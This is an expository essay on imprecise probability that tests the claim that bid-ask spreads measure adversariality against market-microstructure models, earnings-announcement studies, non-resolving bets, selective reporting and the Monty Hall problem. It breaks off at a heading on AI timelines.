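# Bid-ask spreads as a measure of adversariality in imprecise probability

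## The claim, and the betting prices it rests on

Imprecise probability is a branch of probability theory that describes uncertainty with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Someone who knows that a coin is fair can put the probability of heads at 0.5, but someone who knows nothing about the coin may see no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.7, and the theory lets them keep all of these values. Betting gives the range a practical meaning. A person with a range of probabilities will buy a bet at one price, the bid, and sell it at a higher price, the ask. The difference is the bid-ask spread. The name comes from finance, where a dealer in shares buys at one price and sells at a slightly higher one.

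Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *Imprecise Probability I*, a comment of about a page on the forum LessWrong, interprets that gap. Its subtitle states the whole claim, that "the Bid-Ask Spread measures Adversariality". On this view, people hold their two prices apart when someone else may be about to take advantage of them, and the size of the gap reflects the size of the threat. The comment contains a definition, a few remarks and four examples, but no theorem, and it leaves "adversariality" undefined. The meaning that fits most of the examples is how far someone else can use knowledge or choice against the bettor.

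### Where the claim appeared

This note is a comment on Gietelink Oldenziel's LessWrong "shortform", a page for brief notes where, according to the author's profile, most of the author's writing appears. It belongs to a batch for the third blogpost day of Refine, an incubator for new AI alignment researchers. *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week*, the organisers' list of that day's posts, includes the batch and explains that the programme was then pushing participants to generate ideas and get feedback, "with less focus on legibility", and would turn to legibility in October. *What I Learned Running Refine*, published on 24 November 2022 by Conjecture, the company behind Refine, reports that the first cohort of five had finished a few weeks earlier and that the company planned no other. The comment therefore dates from 2022, probably September, and can fairly be read as a sketch posted to get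 reactions.

### From one price to two

A ticket on event A is a bet that pays 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. The statistician Bruno de Finetti identified a person's degree of belief in A with the one price they consider fair for that ticket. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* illustrates the rules with a price of 70 cents for a ticket that pays one euro. The person who names the price must buy or sell tickets at that price, and an opponent chooses which and how many. The opponent may also combine tickets on several events.

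Under these rules, inconsistent prices expose a person to a sure loss. Suppose someone names 0.7 for a ticket on A and 0.5 for a ticket on not-A. The opponent sells them both tickets for a total of 1.2. Exactly one ticket pays out 1, so they lose 0.2 whatever happens. A combination of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. De Finetti showed that a person is safe from Dutch books if and only if their prices obey the axioms of probability, which in this case require the two prices to add up to 1.

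De Finetti's fair price is one at which a person commits both to buy and to sell a bet, but avoiding a sure loss doesn't require the buying and selling prices to be equal. C.A.B. Smith in 1961 and, independently, Peter Williams in the 1970s let them differ. De Finetti made only a few remarks on such theories, mostly critical, though Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, add that the theory he knew was still poorly developed.

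The two prices follow from a credal set, which takes the place of the single probability distribution. A credal set $C$ is a closed convex set of distributions. "Convex" means that any weighted average of two members is also a member, so the probabilities that the members give to A fill an unbroken interval. "Closed" means that the interval includes its endpoints. Those endpoints are the lower and upper probability of A:

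$$\underline{P}(A) = \min_{p \in C} p(A), \qquad \overline{P}(A) = \max_{p \in C} p(A).$$

The lower probability $\underline{P}(A)$ is the most the agent will pay for a ticket on $A$, and the upper probability $\overline{P}(A)$ is the least it will sell one for. The spread is $\overline{P}(A) - \underline{P}(A)$.

Suppose the members of a credal set assign A probabilities from 0.3 to 0.6. If the agent buys a ticket at price $x$, its expected profit under a member $p$ is $p(A) - x$, which is at worst $0.3 - x$. If it sells at $x$, its expected profit is $x - p(A)$, which is at worst $x - 0.6$. An agent that trades only when no member gives it an expected loss behaves as follows.

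| Price of the ticket | Worst expected profit from buying | Worst expected profit from selling | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.40 | buys |
| 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | buys |
| 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.15 | declines |
| 0.60 | −0.30 | 0 | sells |
| 0.75 | −0.45 | +0.15 | sells |

The spread is 0.3, and the agent neither buys nor sells at prices inside it. An agent with a single probability of 0.45 would buy at any price below 0.45 and sell at any price above it.

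The prices for A also fix the prices for not-A. Every member of the set satisfies $p(A) = 1 - p(\text{not-}A)$, so $p(A)$ is largest exactly where $p(\text{not-}A)$ is smallest, and therefore

$$\overline{P}(A) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not-}A).$$

In the example, not-A has probabilities from 0.4 to 0.7, and $0.6 = 1 - 0.4$. Selling a ticket on A for 0.6 is the same transaction as buying a ticket on not-A for 0.4, because either way the agent loses 0.4 if A happens and gains 0.6 if it does not. A and not-A therefore always have the same spread.

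An opponent cannot use two such prices to guarantee that the agent loses money. In the example, an opponent who sells the agent both tickets loses money, receiving $0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$ and paying out 1. An opponent who buys both also loses, paying $0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3$ and collecting 1. For the general proof, let $p$ be any member of the credal set. The agent never buys a ticket for more than the ticket's expected value under $p$ and never sells one for less, so each of the agent's bets has an expected profit of at least zero under $p$, and so does any finite sum of them. A combination that lost money in every possible outcome would have a negative expected profit under $p$, so no such combination exists.

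This protection works only against an opponent who looks for inconsistencies among the prices. An opponent who knows that A is false can still profit by selling the agent a ticket on A for 0.3.

As Wheeler puts it, an agent with two prices must avoid sure losses but may forgo a sure gain. The philosopher Adam Elga based an objection on this in 2010, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a version of it. A coin has an unknown bias, so the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails. Another, offered straight afterwards, wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each bet has an expected value anywhere between −10 and 15, so the agent may turn it down, yet the two together pay 5 for certain. Elga argued that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both. Others produced a rule that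 does, and Elga conceded the point in an erratum, though that rule has odd consequences in other decision problems. The example still shows that an agent with a wide spread can miss good trades.

### Betting odds as beliefs

In a companion comment, Gietelink Oldenziel describes a view called Dutch Book Fundamentalism, which holds that a person's beliefs are the odds at which they will offer and take bets, provided that nobody can make a Dutch book against them. In special cases, one can derive a probability distribution from these odds. Most people who use Dutch book arguments instead treat beliefs as separate from bets and use bets to test them.

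The inspiration comes partly from Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, who rebuilt probability theory from betting games. Their approach is close to the credal-set tradition. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) establishes a correspondence between their approach and Peter Walley's behavioural theory, so results from either theory can be carried over to the other. Walley's 1991 book is the standard source for interpreting lower and upper probabilities as buying and selling prices.

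If beliefs are odds, a market models a believer better than a probability distribution does. A market has an order book, which lists the standing offers to buy and sell, with their prices and quantities. A single probability of 0.45 corresponds to a very simple book, in which the agent will buy or sell at 0.45 with everything it owns. In a real book, the best bid and the best ask differ, each offer covers a limited quantity, and the asking price rises as buyers use up the cheaper offers. Some traders decline to bet on some events at all. A credal set captures the gap between the prices but not the quantities. Gietelink Oldenziel admits that the right way to formalise the rest is still unclear.

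A market also prices combinations of events, and those prices can contain information that the prices of single events lack. In Wheeler's example, a flipped soup can may land on its top (heads), side or bottom (tails). Two credal sets give the same probability ranges for these outcomes: 0.15 to 0.50 for heads, 0.25 to 0.60 for side and 0.15 to 0.50 for tails. But for a bet that wins 1 on side and loses 1 on tails, the asking price is 0.45 under one set and 0.35 under the other. The bid, which is the lowest expected value, is −0.25 under both, so the spreads are 0.70 and 0.60. Two agents can therefore have identical spreads on every single-outcome ticket and still differ in how cautiously they bet, which makes it hard to speak of a single spread for a situation.

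A more basic objection to treating odds as beliefs comes from the philosopher Jon Williamson. He argues that one-sided prices are a poor guide to what anyone believes, because a person may refuse every bet except at wildly favourable odds, and we learn nothing about their opinion from the refusals. A single price that commits the person to both sides of the bet is at least informative. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Mark Kaplan, is that a number someone names only because the rules require one is falsely precise. Both points seem right, which is a problem for Gietelink Oldenziel's use of the spread, because it can reflect a person's state of belief but can also reflect plain reluctance to bet.

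### Chance and ignorance

Before discussing adversaries, *Imprecise Probability I* says that the spread "in many ways" measures the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, an older distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to chance, such as the fall of a coin that everyone knows to be fair. Epistemic uncertainty is due to ignorance, such as not knowing how the coin is weighted.

The two coins show what is right about this. For the fair coin the credal set has one member, the bid and the ask are both 0.5, and the spread is 0, even though the outcome is as chancy as a coin toss can be. For the coin of unknown bias the credal set may include every probability from 0 to 1, and then the spread is 1. So "difference" is a loose word here. The spread ignores chance and responds to ignorance. The formula for not-A points the same way, since it allows one to rewrite the spread as

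$$1 - \underline{P}(A) - \underline{P}(\text{not-}A).$$

If the lower probability of an event is the degree to which the evidence supports it, the spread on A is what remains of a total support of 1 after subtracting the support for A and the support for not-A. The Stanford Encyclopedia interprets this remainder as the degree to which the evidence supports neither A nor not-A.

Reading a wide spread as a lack of evidence fails when the evidence conflicts. Suppose two equally reliable witnesses have examined the coin, and one reports a bias towards heads and the other towards tails. A credal set that respects both reports has a wide spread, even though both witnesses have provided evidence about the coin. Walley tentatively suggested using the spread to measure how much evidence a person has, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the suggestion because of this case.

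Gietelink Oldenziel returned to the distinction in *Concept splintering in Imprecise Probability*, another comment from the batch. Definitions that are equivalent for a single distribution can differ for a credal set, often splitting into an aleatoric and an epistemic version. A credal set can be symmetric between heads and tails because each of its members is, which for a coin means that each gives heads exactly 0.5. It can also be symmetric only as a whole. If its members give heads every probability from 0.3 to 0.7, swapping heads and tails leaves the set unchanged, although most of its members favor one side. The spread is 0 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so it distinguishes knowing that a coin is symmetric from having no reason to think it asymmetric. Similarly, for independence, the rule that joint probabilities multiply is no longer equivalent to the rule that learning *y*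 leaves the probability of *x* unchanged.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) find existing machine-learning discussions of these two kinds of uncertainty incoherent, and suggest that the distinction is "insufficiently expressive" for all the distinct quantities researchers want to discuss. They are writing about the predictions of machine-learning models, so their criticism does not automatically apply to credal sets, but it does fit the case of an opponent who chooses which bets to accept. Such an opponent is hard to classify as chance, and calling the problem ignorance hides the danger that comes from the opponent's choices depending on what the bettor does not know.

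### Two readings of the claim

Gietelink Oldenziel's comment moves quickly from ignorance to adversaries. It links the spread to epistemic uncertainty, adds that this is "particularly relevant in adversarial situations", and mentions that such situations interest Vanessa Kosoy, the co-author of infra-Bayesianism. It then gives examples: company earnings calls, bets that may never resolve, selective reporting, and forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. These examples are the only argument for the step, and they could support either of two claims.

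One claim is that a rational agent should widen its spread when it faces an adversary, by lowering its bid, raising its ask, or both. Defending this claim requires a model of what the adversary knows or can do, and a calculation showing that a wider spread leaves the agent better off even after counting the good trades it misses.

The other claim, the one in the title, is about measurement. It holds that an observer who sees the two prices can tell how adversarial the situation is. This requires much more than the claim about action, because a good measure responds to little besides the thing it measures, and a coin of unknown bias already has the widest possible spread with no opponent involved. The claim about action could be entirely correct even if the claim about measurement failed, just as fires cause smoke but smoke is a poor measure of fire in a town full of chimneys.

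Suppose someone bids 0.3 and asks 0.6 for a ticket on A. They may have a credal set running from 0.3 to 0.6 and no thought of an opponent, or they may have a single probability of about 0.45 and suspect that anyone eager to trade with them knows something. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, showed that betting against an opponent with hidden information can produce the same spread that economists usually attribute to a dislike of uncertainty. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made a related argument in 2009. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, people reasonably suspect that whoever offers them a bet has some advantage, and this suspicion can explain a reluctance to bet on unknown odds without any credal set. Their argument supports the claim about action, because it makes caution towards a possible adversary look sensible, but it weakens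 the claim about measurement, because an observer cannot tell from the two prices whether suspicion or ignorance produced them.

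## How a better-informed counterparty creates a spread

The first example in *Imprecise Probability I* is the earnings call, a conference call on which a company's managers present its latest results. Gietelink Oldenziel writes that the spread on the company's shares increases when the call comes in, because the market expects new private information and protects itself against the people who have it. Economists call this danger adverse selection, in which better-informed people accept only bets that are bad for whoever offered them. Share dealers face it constantly because they name both prices and their customers then choose whether to buy or sell. Of the comment's four examples, this one has the most economic theory behind it, and the claim holds up best here.

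### Spreads around earnings announcements

Spreads do widen, though the timing differs a little from the example. Lee, Mucklow and Ready (1993), in *Spreads, Depths, and the Impact of Earnings Information*, found that spreads on the New York Stock Exchange widened before earnings announcements, and that fewer shares were on offer at the quoted prices. Both effects were stronger before announcements that moved the share price more. Spreads were also wider afterwards, but that effect faded quickly once the researchers controlled for trading volume. The early widening makes sense because the announcement itself is public, so the risk to whoever quotes the prices comes from traders who know its contents beforehand.

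Their advantage can briefly outlast the announcement, because some traders read faster than others. *Warp speed price moves* (2026) covers 50 large US companies from 2008 to 2020. When Apple released its results on 30 July 2020, trading began 15 milliseconds later, and more than 800 trades followed within the first second. Some of the earliest trades possibly came from algorithms accepting old offers before the people who had made them could change them. For those few milliseconds, anyone who has processed a public announcement is an informed trader. Spreads are also much wider after hours, when most companies report, than during the regular session, but this gap does not show the effect of earnings news, because after-hours trading is thin on ordinary evenings too.

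In *Earnings announcements, private information, and liquidity*, Furfine followed ten very large New York companies from 2001 to 2004 and found that spreads tended to rise modestly on the first trading day after earnings announcements. IBM's spread, which averaged 5.23 cents, rose by about a quarter, or 1.4 cents. For most of the ten companies the rise was not statistically significant. Furfine also estimated how strongly orders moved the price, and considers this a better indicator of the private information in trading than the spread. It fell after announcements, by up to a third, even though spreads tended to rise.

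### The dealer's break-even prices

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed how informed customers alone can produce a spread. In their model, applied here to a ticket on A, the dealer gives A a probability of $p$ and one customer arrives. With probability $\rho$, the informed share, the customer knows whether A is true, and buys if it is and sells if it is not. Otherwise the customer trades for an unrelated reason, such as needing cash, and is equally likely to buy or sell. The dealer cannot tell the two kinds of customer apart, and competition from other dealers pushes the dealer's expected profit on each trade to zero.

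If A is true, the customer buys with probability $\rho + (1-\rho)/2 = (1+\rho)/2$. If A is false, only an uninformed customer buys, with probability $(1-\rho)/2$. A purchase is therefore evidence for A. To break even, the dealer must charge what the ticket is worth given that somebody wants to buy it, which Bayes' theorem supplies:

$$\text{ask} = P(A \mid \text{customer buys}) = \frac{p(1+\rho)}{1+\rho(2p-1)}.$$

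The same reasoning about a customer who sells gives

$$\text{bid} = P(A \mid \text{customer sells}) = \frac{p(1-\rho)}{1-\rho(2p-1)}.$$

If $p = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the ask is 0.6 and the bid is 0.4. Of 1,000 customers, about 200 are informed, and 100 of those buy, paying 0.6 for a ticket worth 1. The dealer loses 40 on them. About 400 uninformed customers also buy, and their tickets are worth 0.5 on average, so the dealer gains 0.1 on each, or 40 in total, which offsets the loss to the informed buyers. A dealer who traded at a single price of 0.5 would break even with the uninformed but lose 0.5 to every informed customer, or 100 in total. So the claim about action is right in this setting, and somebody who faces informed customers should set an ask above their bid.

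The claim about measurement also gets its best case here. At $p = 0.5$ the formulas reduce to $(1+\rho)/2$ and $(1-\rho)/2$, and the spread equals $\rho$ exactly. An observer could read the share of informed traders straight off the two prices. At other values of $p$ the spread is

$$\frac{4\rho\,p(1-p)}{1-\rho^2(2p-1)^2},$$

which depends on the dealer's opinion as well as on the customers. With the informed share fixed at 0.2:

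| Dealer's probability of A | Bid | Ask | Spread | Odds at the ask ÷ odds at the bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 2.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.609 | 0.778 | 0.169 | 2.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.857 | 0.931 | 0.074 | 2.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.993 | 0.008 | 2.25 |

In every row, one customer in five knows the answer, yet the spread falls from 0.20 to less than 0.01. Someone who mistook the third row's spread of 0.074 for the share of informed customers would conclude that about one in fourteen was informed.

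Whether this counts against the claim depends on what "adversariality" means. The spread is a poor guide to how many informed people there are unless the observer also knows $p$, but it is a fairly good guide to how much they can take from the dealer. A dealer who quoted the single price $p$ would lose an average of $2\rho p(1-p)$ per customer. That loss is 0.10 in the first row and 0.036 in the third, and the spread is close to twice the loss in both. The loss is small when the dealer is already nearly sure of A, because an informed customer then has little left to exploit.

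The last column of the table gives another way to find the informed share. Odds are the probability of A divided by the probability of not-A. A purchase multiplies the dealer's odds by $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, and a sale divides them by the same number. The ratio of the ask odds to the bid odds is therefore $\left(\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\right)^2$, which does not depend on $p$. If the model is right, the bid and the ask together determine the informed share, though their difference alone does not.

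The dealer in this model has a single probability $p$ rather than a credal set. The bid and ask are conditional probabilities from the same distribution, given a sale and a purchase respectively, so the spread involves no imprecise belief.

### When the offer of a bet is evidence

The people who first proposed measuring beliefs by bets knew about this problem, as two quotations at the head of Morris's paper show. Frank Ramsey thought the method fundamentally sound but warned that offering someone a bet "may inevitably alter his state of opinion". In a footnote added in 1964 to a 1937 essay, de Finetti conceded that whoever accepts a bet against us may have better information, and that dealing with this would require game theory. Émile Borel had made the point earlier about poker, where an opponent's large bet suggests a good hand and so changes the judgement that the bet is about.

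In Morris's model both sides have private information, whereas in Glosten and Milgrom's only the customers do. One person considers betting on A and another against it. An outsider sets the price, so it reveals nothing about what either person knows. Each has a private signal $s$ between 0 and 1, with density $2s$ if A is true and $2(1-s)$ if A is false, so high signals favour A. They start from different probabilities for A, and each knows the other's. They answer at the same time, and the bet goes ahead only if both accept.

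The supporter accepts if their signal is at least some threshold $h$, and the opponent accepts if theirs is at most some threshold $l$. Each must allow for what the other's acceptance reveals. Write $O_F$ and $O_A$ for the prior odds on A of the person betting for it and the person betting against it. At the thresholds both are just willing to bet at the offered odds, so

$$O_F \cdot \frac{h}{1-h} \cdot \frac{l}{2-l} \;=\; O_A \cdot \frac{l}{1-l} \cdot \frac{1+h}{1-h}.$$

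On each side, the second factor is the news in the person's own signal and the third is the news in the other person's willingness to bet. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{O_F}{O_A} = \left(1+\frac{1}{h}\right)\left(1+\frac{1}{1-l}\right).$$

Neither $h$ nor $1-l$ can exceed 1, so each bracket is at least 2 and the product is at least 4. It equals 4 only at $h=1$ and $l=0$, where practically no signal is good enough to bet on. Betting therefore requires prior odds that differ by more than a factor of four. Two people who put A at two-thirds and one-third, a large disagreement by most standards, have odds of 2 and 1/2. These differ by exactly a factor of four, so the two won't bet with each other at any price.

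With priors of 0.75 and 0.25 the factor is nine, and they sometimes bet. Suppose the supporter gets a signal of 0.5, which favours neither side and leaves their probability at 0.75. They will still pay no more than 0.50 for a ticket, because the opponent accepts that price only with a signal of 0.5 or lower, and learning this cuts the supporter's odds from 3:1 to 1:1. The supporter also won't bet against A at any price below 1. They therefore refuse every bet at prices between 0.50 and 1, even though they have a single, precise probability of 0.75.

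Morris shows that if a person's signal is neutral, making their source of information more accurate widens their spread in both directions, because the other side becomes warier of them and any acceptance becomes worse news. A wide spread can therefore belong to the better-informed party, which makes this the paper's most damaging result for the claim that spreads measure adversariality.

The two-price pattern can also disappear. Suppose one person gives A a prior probability of 5/6 and another gives it 1/2, and each receives a signal, good or bad, that is right two times in three. If the first person's signal is bad, they will buy a ticket at 0.70, refuse one at 0.60, and buy again at 0.55. At 0.70 the second person bets against A whatever their signal, so the first person learns nothing from their acceptance and keeps a probability of 5/7. Below 2/3, the second person bets against A only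 after a bad signal, and learning this lowers the first person's probability to 5/9. Morris shows that any finite set of signals allows priors that break the pattern, and that a well-behaved bid and ask require signals that vary continuously and smoothly enough. Otherwise there may be no single highest buying price from which to compute a spread.

### Reading insiders off the odds

In papers published between 1991 and 1993, Hyun Song Shin applied a model of informed trading much like Glosten and Milgrom's to British horse racing, and used bookmakers' odds to estimate how much of the betting came from insiders. An observer would have to do something similar to use bid-ask spreads as a measure of adversariality.

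A bookmaker normally sells tickets and does not buy them, but selling a ticket on not-A is the same transaction as buying one on A, so the bid on A is 1 minus the asking price on not-A. In a race between two horses, the spread is therefore the amount by which the two asking prices add up to more than 1. With $p = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.2$, each ticket costs 0.6, the total is 1.2, and the excess of 0.2 is again the informed share.

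Shin's model also implies a larger spread on unlikely winners. Morris explains that a customer's willingness to back an outsider conveys more information than their willingness to back a favourite. Glosten and Milgrom's formula gives the same result when the ask is measured relative to the dealer's own probability. At $\rho = 0.2$, a ticket on an event with a probability of 0.9 costs about 3 per cent more than the dealer thinks it is worth, and a ticket on one with a probability of 0.1 costs 43 per cent more. An estimate of insider betting has to correct for this, or it will be too high for races with many outsiders.

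The spread also reflects the ordinary costs of being a dealer. Handling orders takes time and money. A dealer who buys more than it sells builds up inventory that is costly to hold, and a risk-averse dealer wants payment for the chance that the inventory loses value. A dealer with few competitors can also charge more. Glosten and Milgrom set all of these to zero to isolate the effect of information, and do not suggest that information is the only source of real spreads. Even in their model, the spread widens when uninformed customers become more sensitive to price, although nobody has become better informed.

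A record of past trades helps separate these causes. When a purchase reveals information, the price rises and has no tendency to fall back. When the dealer only adds a fee, the price rises with a purchase and falls back with the next sale. Suppose the dealer adds a cost $c$ to the ask and subtracts it from the bid, and that purchases and sales are equally likely. Glosten and Milgrom's formula for the covariance of successive price changes then simplifies to $-c$ times half the spread. For a spread of 0.20, the covariance is 0 if the spread comes entirely from informed trading and −0.01 if it comes entirely from costs.

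*Earnings announcements and the components of the bid‐ask spread*, which uses London Stock Exchange data, reports that the part of the spread due to unequal information rises significantly around announcements, while the parts due to inventory and order processing fall. The total spread still rises, but by less than the informational part. This supports Gietelink Oldenziel's explanation of the example. It also means the change in the raw spread understates the change in the threat from better-informed traders.

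### More informed traders, same spread

The link between the informed share and the spread weakens further as trading continues. Informed customers reveal what they know by trading, so the dealer learns faster when there are more of them, and the spread can end up narrower. Suppose A is true and the dealer starts at $p = 0.5$. With an informed share of 0.2, a typical record of 20 trades has 12 purchases and 8 sales, and the spread falls from 0.20 to 0.11. With an informed share of 0.4, a typical record has 14 purchases and 6 sales, and the spread falls from 0.40 to 0.002. Glosten and Milgrom show that more insiders mean a wider spread, but they warn that this result compares markets with the same trading history, so over time it applies only just after the insiders have learned something.

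A market can also shut down. If uninformed customers refuse bad prices, each widening of the spread drives some of them away and raises the share of informed traders among those who remain. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, an informed share of 0.3 can leave the dealer with no ask at which it breaks even. Trade then stops, so the insiders no longer reveal their information by trading, and the market stays closed until that information gets out some other way or they leave. While the market is closed, there is no spread to observe, even though the threat from insiders is at its most serious.

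In these examples the outcome of A is fixed, so the dealer eventually learns it. In *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity*, Roşu (2022) studies a value that keeps moving, as a company's does. In the basic version, the value takes a random step before each trade, and informed traders see where it has gone. The long-run spread is twice the typical size of a step, whatever share of traders is informed, because two effects cancel exactly. When few traders are informed, any one order is unlikely to come from someone who knows the value. But the dealer has also learned little from past orders and may be far out of date, which gives each informed trader a larger advantage.

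In Roşu's illustration, the informed share doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, with the size of a step set to 1. The spread jumps from 2 to almost 4 and then drifts back to 2, while the dealer's uncertainty about the value settles at about half its old level. Someone watching the spread would notice that informed traders had arrived, but would later wrongly conclude that they had left. If several trades occur between steps, a larger informed share instead narrows the average spread.

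The cancellation is exact only when the value can vary without limit. A ticket on A must end up worth 0 or 1, which limits the dealer's uncertainty, and Roşu finds that the offset is then partial. The spread on bets about events, which credal sets usually describe, therefore remains somewhat related to the proportion of informed traders even in the long run, though the relationship may be very weak for company shares, as in the earnings-call example.

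In all of these models, informed traders come to the dealer at random, but real ones can choose when to trade. In *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015) studied activist investors, who buy large stakes in companies to change how they are run and must later disclose their trades to the US regulator on Schedule 13D. Until they disclose, they know something valuable that the market does not. On the days when they bought, the share price tended to rise, as expected, but standard measures of adverse selection and illiquidity were lower than usual. Roşu notes that bid-ask spreads in particular declined.

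Collin-Dufresne and Fos give two reasons why the spread can be narrow when activists are trading. Activists wait for days when trading is easy, so they tend to trade when the spread is already narrow. They also use limit orders, which are standing offers to trade at a stated price, so they quote prices instead of accepting them. We would expect a competent adversary to do both. The spread is therefore a better guide to informed traders who arrive at random than to those who plan around it, even though "adversarial" describes the second group better.

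## Unresolved bets, selective reporting and AI timelines

In the earnings-call example, the dealer loses money to customers who know more. The other three examples in *Imprecise Probability I*, which have no such customers, concern bets that may never resolve, people who report only the news that suits them, and forecasts of when AI will outperform humans. All three have a gap between two prices or probabilities, but only selective reporting involves an adversary.

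### Bets that never resolve

Suppose a company is testing a drug, and A is the event that the drug works. A ticket on A pays 1 if the company reports success, and a ticket on not-A pays 1 if it reports failure. If the company never reports, neither ticket pays. Let $a$ and $b$ be the values of the tickets on A and not-A, and let $u$ be the probability that the company never reports. Then $a + b = 1 - u$.

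If selling a ticket on A still amounts to buying one on not-A, a bettor who values not-A at $b$ asks $1 - b$ for a ticket on A, and the spread is

$$(1 - b) - a = u.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$, the bid is 0.5, the ask is 0.6, and the spread is 0.1, which equals the chance that the bet never resolves. Gietelink Oldenziel says the spread measures this chance. The bettor has a precise probability for each of the three outcomes, but the interval from 0.5 to 0.6 still works as a credal set. For someone who has no idea how the unreported trials turn out, it contains every possible probability that the drug works.

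The spread depends on what happens to the stakes if the bet never resolves. The comment advises anyone who expects no resolution to sell tickets on A, which is profitable if the seller keeps the buyer's money when no report comes. But under that rule a ticket on A costs its seller 0.5 on average, the same as its value to the buyer, so the bettor would buy or sell at 0.5 and has no spread. The spread of 0.1 arises only if the seller must put up the rest of the stake and loses it when the bet never resolves. The comment's trading advice and its claim about the spread therefore assume different rules.

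A refund also removes the spread. If buyers get their money back when no report comes, the break-even price $x$ of a ticket on A satisfies $x = a + ux$, so $x = a/(1-u)$. The price of a ticket on not-A is $b/(1-u)$. The two prices add up to 1, so the bid and the ask coincide, even though the company is as likely as before to stay silent. In the example, the prices are 0.556 and 0.444.

So far nobody has chosen whether the bet resolves. Suppose instead that the bettor's opponent can cancel the bet, with a refund, whenever the opponent would lose. If the bettor buys a ticket on A, the opponent cancels when A is true, so the bettor can only lose or break even. If the bettor sells one, the opponent cancels when A is false. The bettor should therefore bid 0 and ask 1, whatever the probability of A. If the opponent's attempts to cancel succeed one time in five and A has a probability of 0.5, the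 bid is 0.444 and the ask is 0.556. A refund thus removes the spread caused by accidental non-resolution, but not the spread caused by an opponent who chooses when to cancel. This makes the spread a better measure of adversariality for bets with refunds than for bets without them.

### Selective reporting

In the comment's next example, an adversary reveals A if it happens and prevents the bet from resolving if it doesn't. Suppose a drug has a 0.5 chance of working, and the drug company publishes every success and withholds every failure. A ticket on A is worth 0.5, and a ticket on not-A is worth nothing because it can never pay, so the interval runs from 0.5 to 1. The comment recommends buying A and selling not-A, and anyone who can sell a ticket on not-A and keep the money is indeed guaranteed a profit.

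An honest but careless company can produce a spread of the same width:

| What the company publishes | Ticket on A | Ticket on not-A | Interval | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only successes | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Only failures | 0 | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A random half of all results | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.50 |

The bias appears in the position of the interval, which the spread does not measure. The spread can also change even if the company's behaviour stays the same. If the drug has a 0.9 chance of working, a company that publishes only successes withholds the result one time in ten, and the spread falls to 0.1.

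A biased reporter also poses little threat to a bettor who knows the reporting rule. That bettor refuses to buy tickets on not-A and treats the company's silence as proof of failure. Bettors who mistake silence for ordinary delay are at risk. If a bettor knows that the company never publishes failures but not how often it publishes successes, the probability of success given silence could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

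### When the reporting rule is unknown

The Monty Hall puzzle is a well-known case of an unknown reporting rule. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, must open a different door without a car behind it, and then offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. Suppose the host opens door 3. If the car is behind door 2, the host had no choice. If it is behind door 1, the host could have opened either door, and opened door 3 with some probability $q$. By Bayes' theorem,

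$$P(\text{car behind 2} \mid \text{host opens 3}) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + q/3} = \frac{1}{1+q}.$$

The usual answer of 2/3 assumes the host picks at random, so that $q = 1/2$. If he opens door 3 whenever possible, $q = 1$ and switching wins half the time, but if he opens it only when forced, $q = 0$ and switching always wins. A contestant who knows nothing about $q$ should therefore bid 0.5 for a ticket on door 2 and ask 1.

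De Cooman and Zaffalon treat such problems this way in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, making no assumptions about what they call the "incompleteness mechanism", the process that decides what an observer gets to see. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern had already shown that common ways of updating fail here except under very special assumptions. For example, crossing out door 3 and splitting the probability equally between the other two is right only if $q = 1$. In a separate summary, *Updating with incomplete observations* (2014), de Cooman explains that the conservative rule generally gives lower posterior probabilities and leaves some decisions open. Here the rule settles whether to switch, since switching always has at least an even chance of winning, but not whether to pay 0.6 for a ticket on door 2.

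This spread can appear even if the host isn't hostile. Before any door opens, switching wins with probability 2/3 whatever $q$ is, so the spread on "the car is not behind door 1" is 0. Once the host opens either door, the spread rises to 0.5, but no choice of $q$ can reduce the overall success rate of a contestant who always switches.

A third person who knows the host's habits is more dangerous. If $q = 1$ and the host opens door 3, a ticket on door 2 is worth only 0.5, and this person can sell it to a contestant who still values it at 2/3. If the host opens door 2 instead, the car is certainly behind door 3, and the same person can buy a ticket on door 3 for 2/3. The wide spread protects against both trades, which supports the claim about action. But the spread is just as wide when nobody present knows $q$, so its width can't be used to tell whether an informed person is present.

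Partial knowledge of the rule narrows the spread. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2014) extended the approach to reporting processes that are only partly unknown, so that the observer need be "neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic". If the contestant knows that $q$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability for door 2 lies between 0.625 and 0.714, and the spread falls from 0.5 to 0.09. If the host may choose whether to open a door at all, and the contestant doesn't know how he chooses, the spread rises to 1. For example, he might offer the switch only to contestants who have picked the car, so that switching always loses. In all these versions the spread measures how little the contestant knows about the reporting rule, including whether the host is hostile.

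### Two ways to ask about AI timelines

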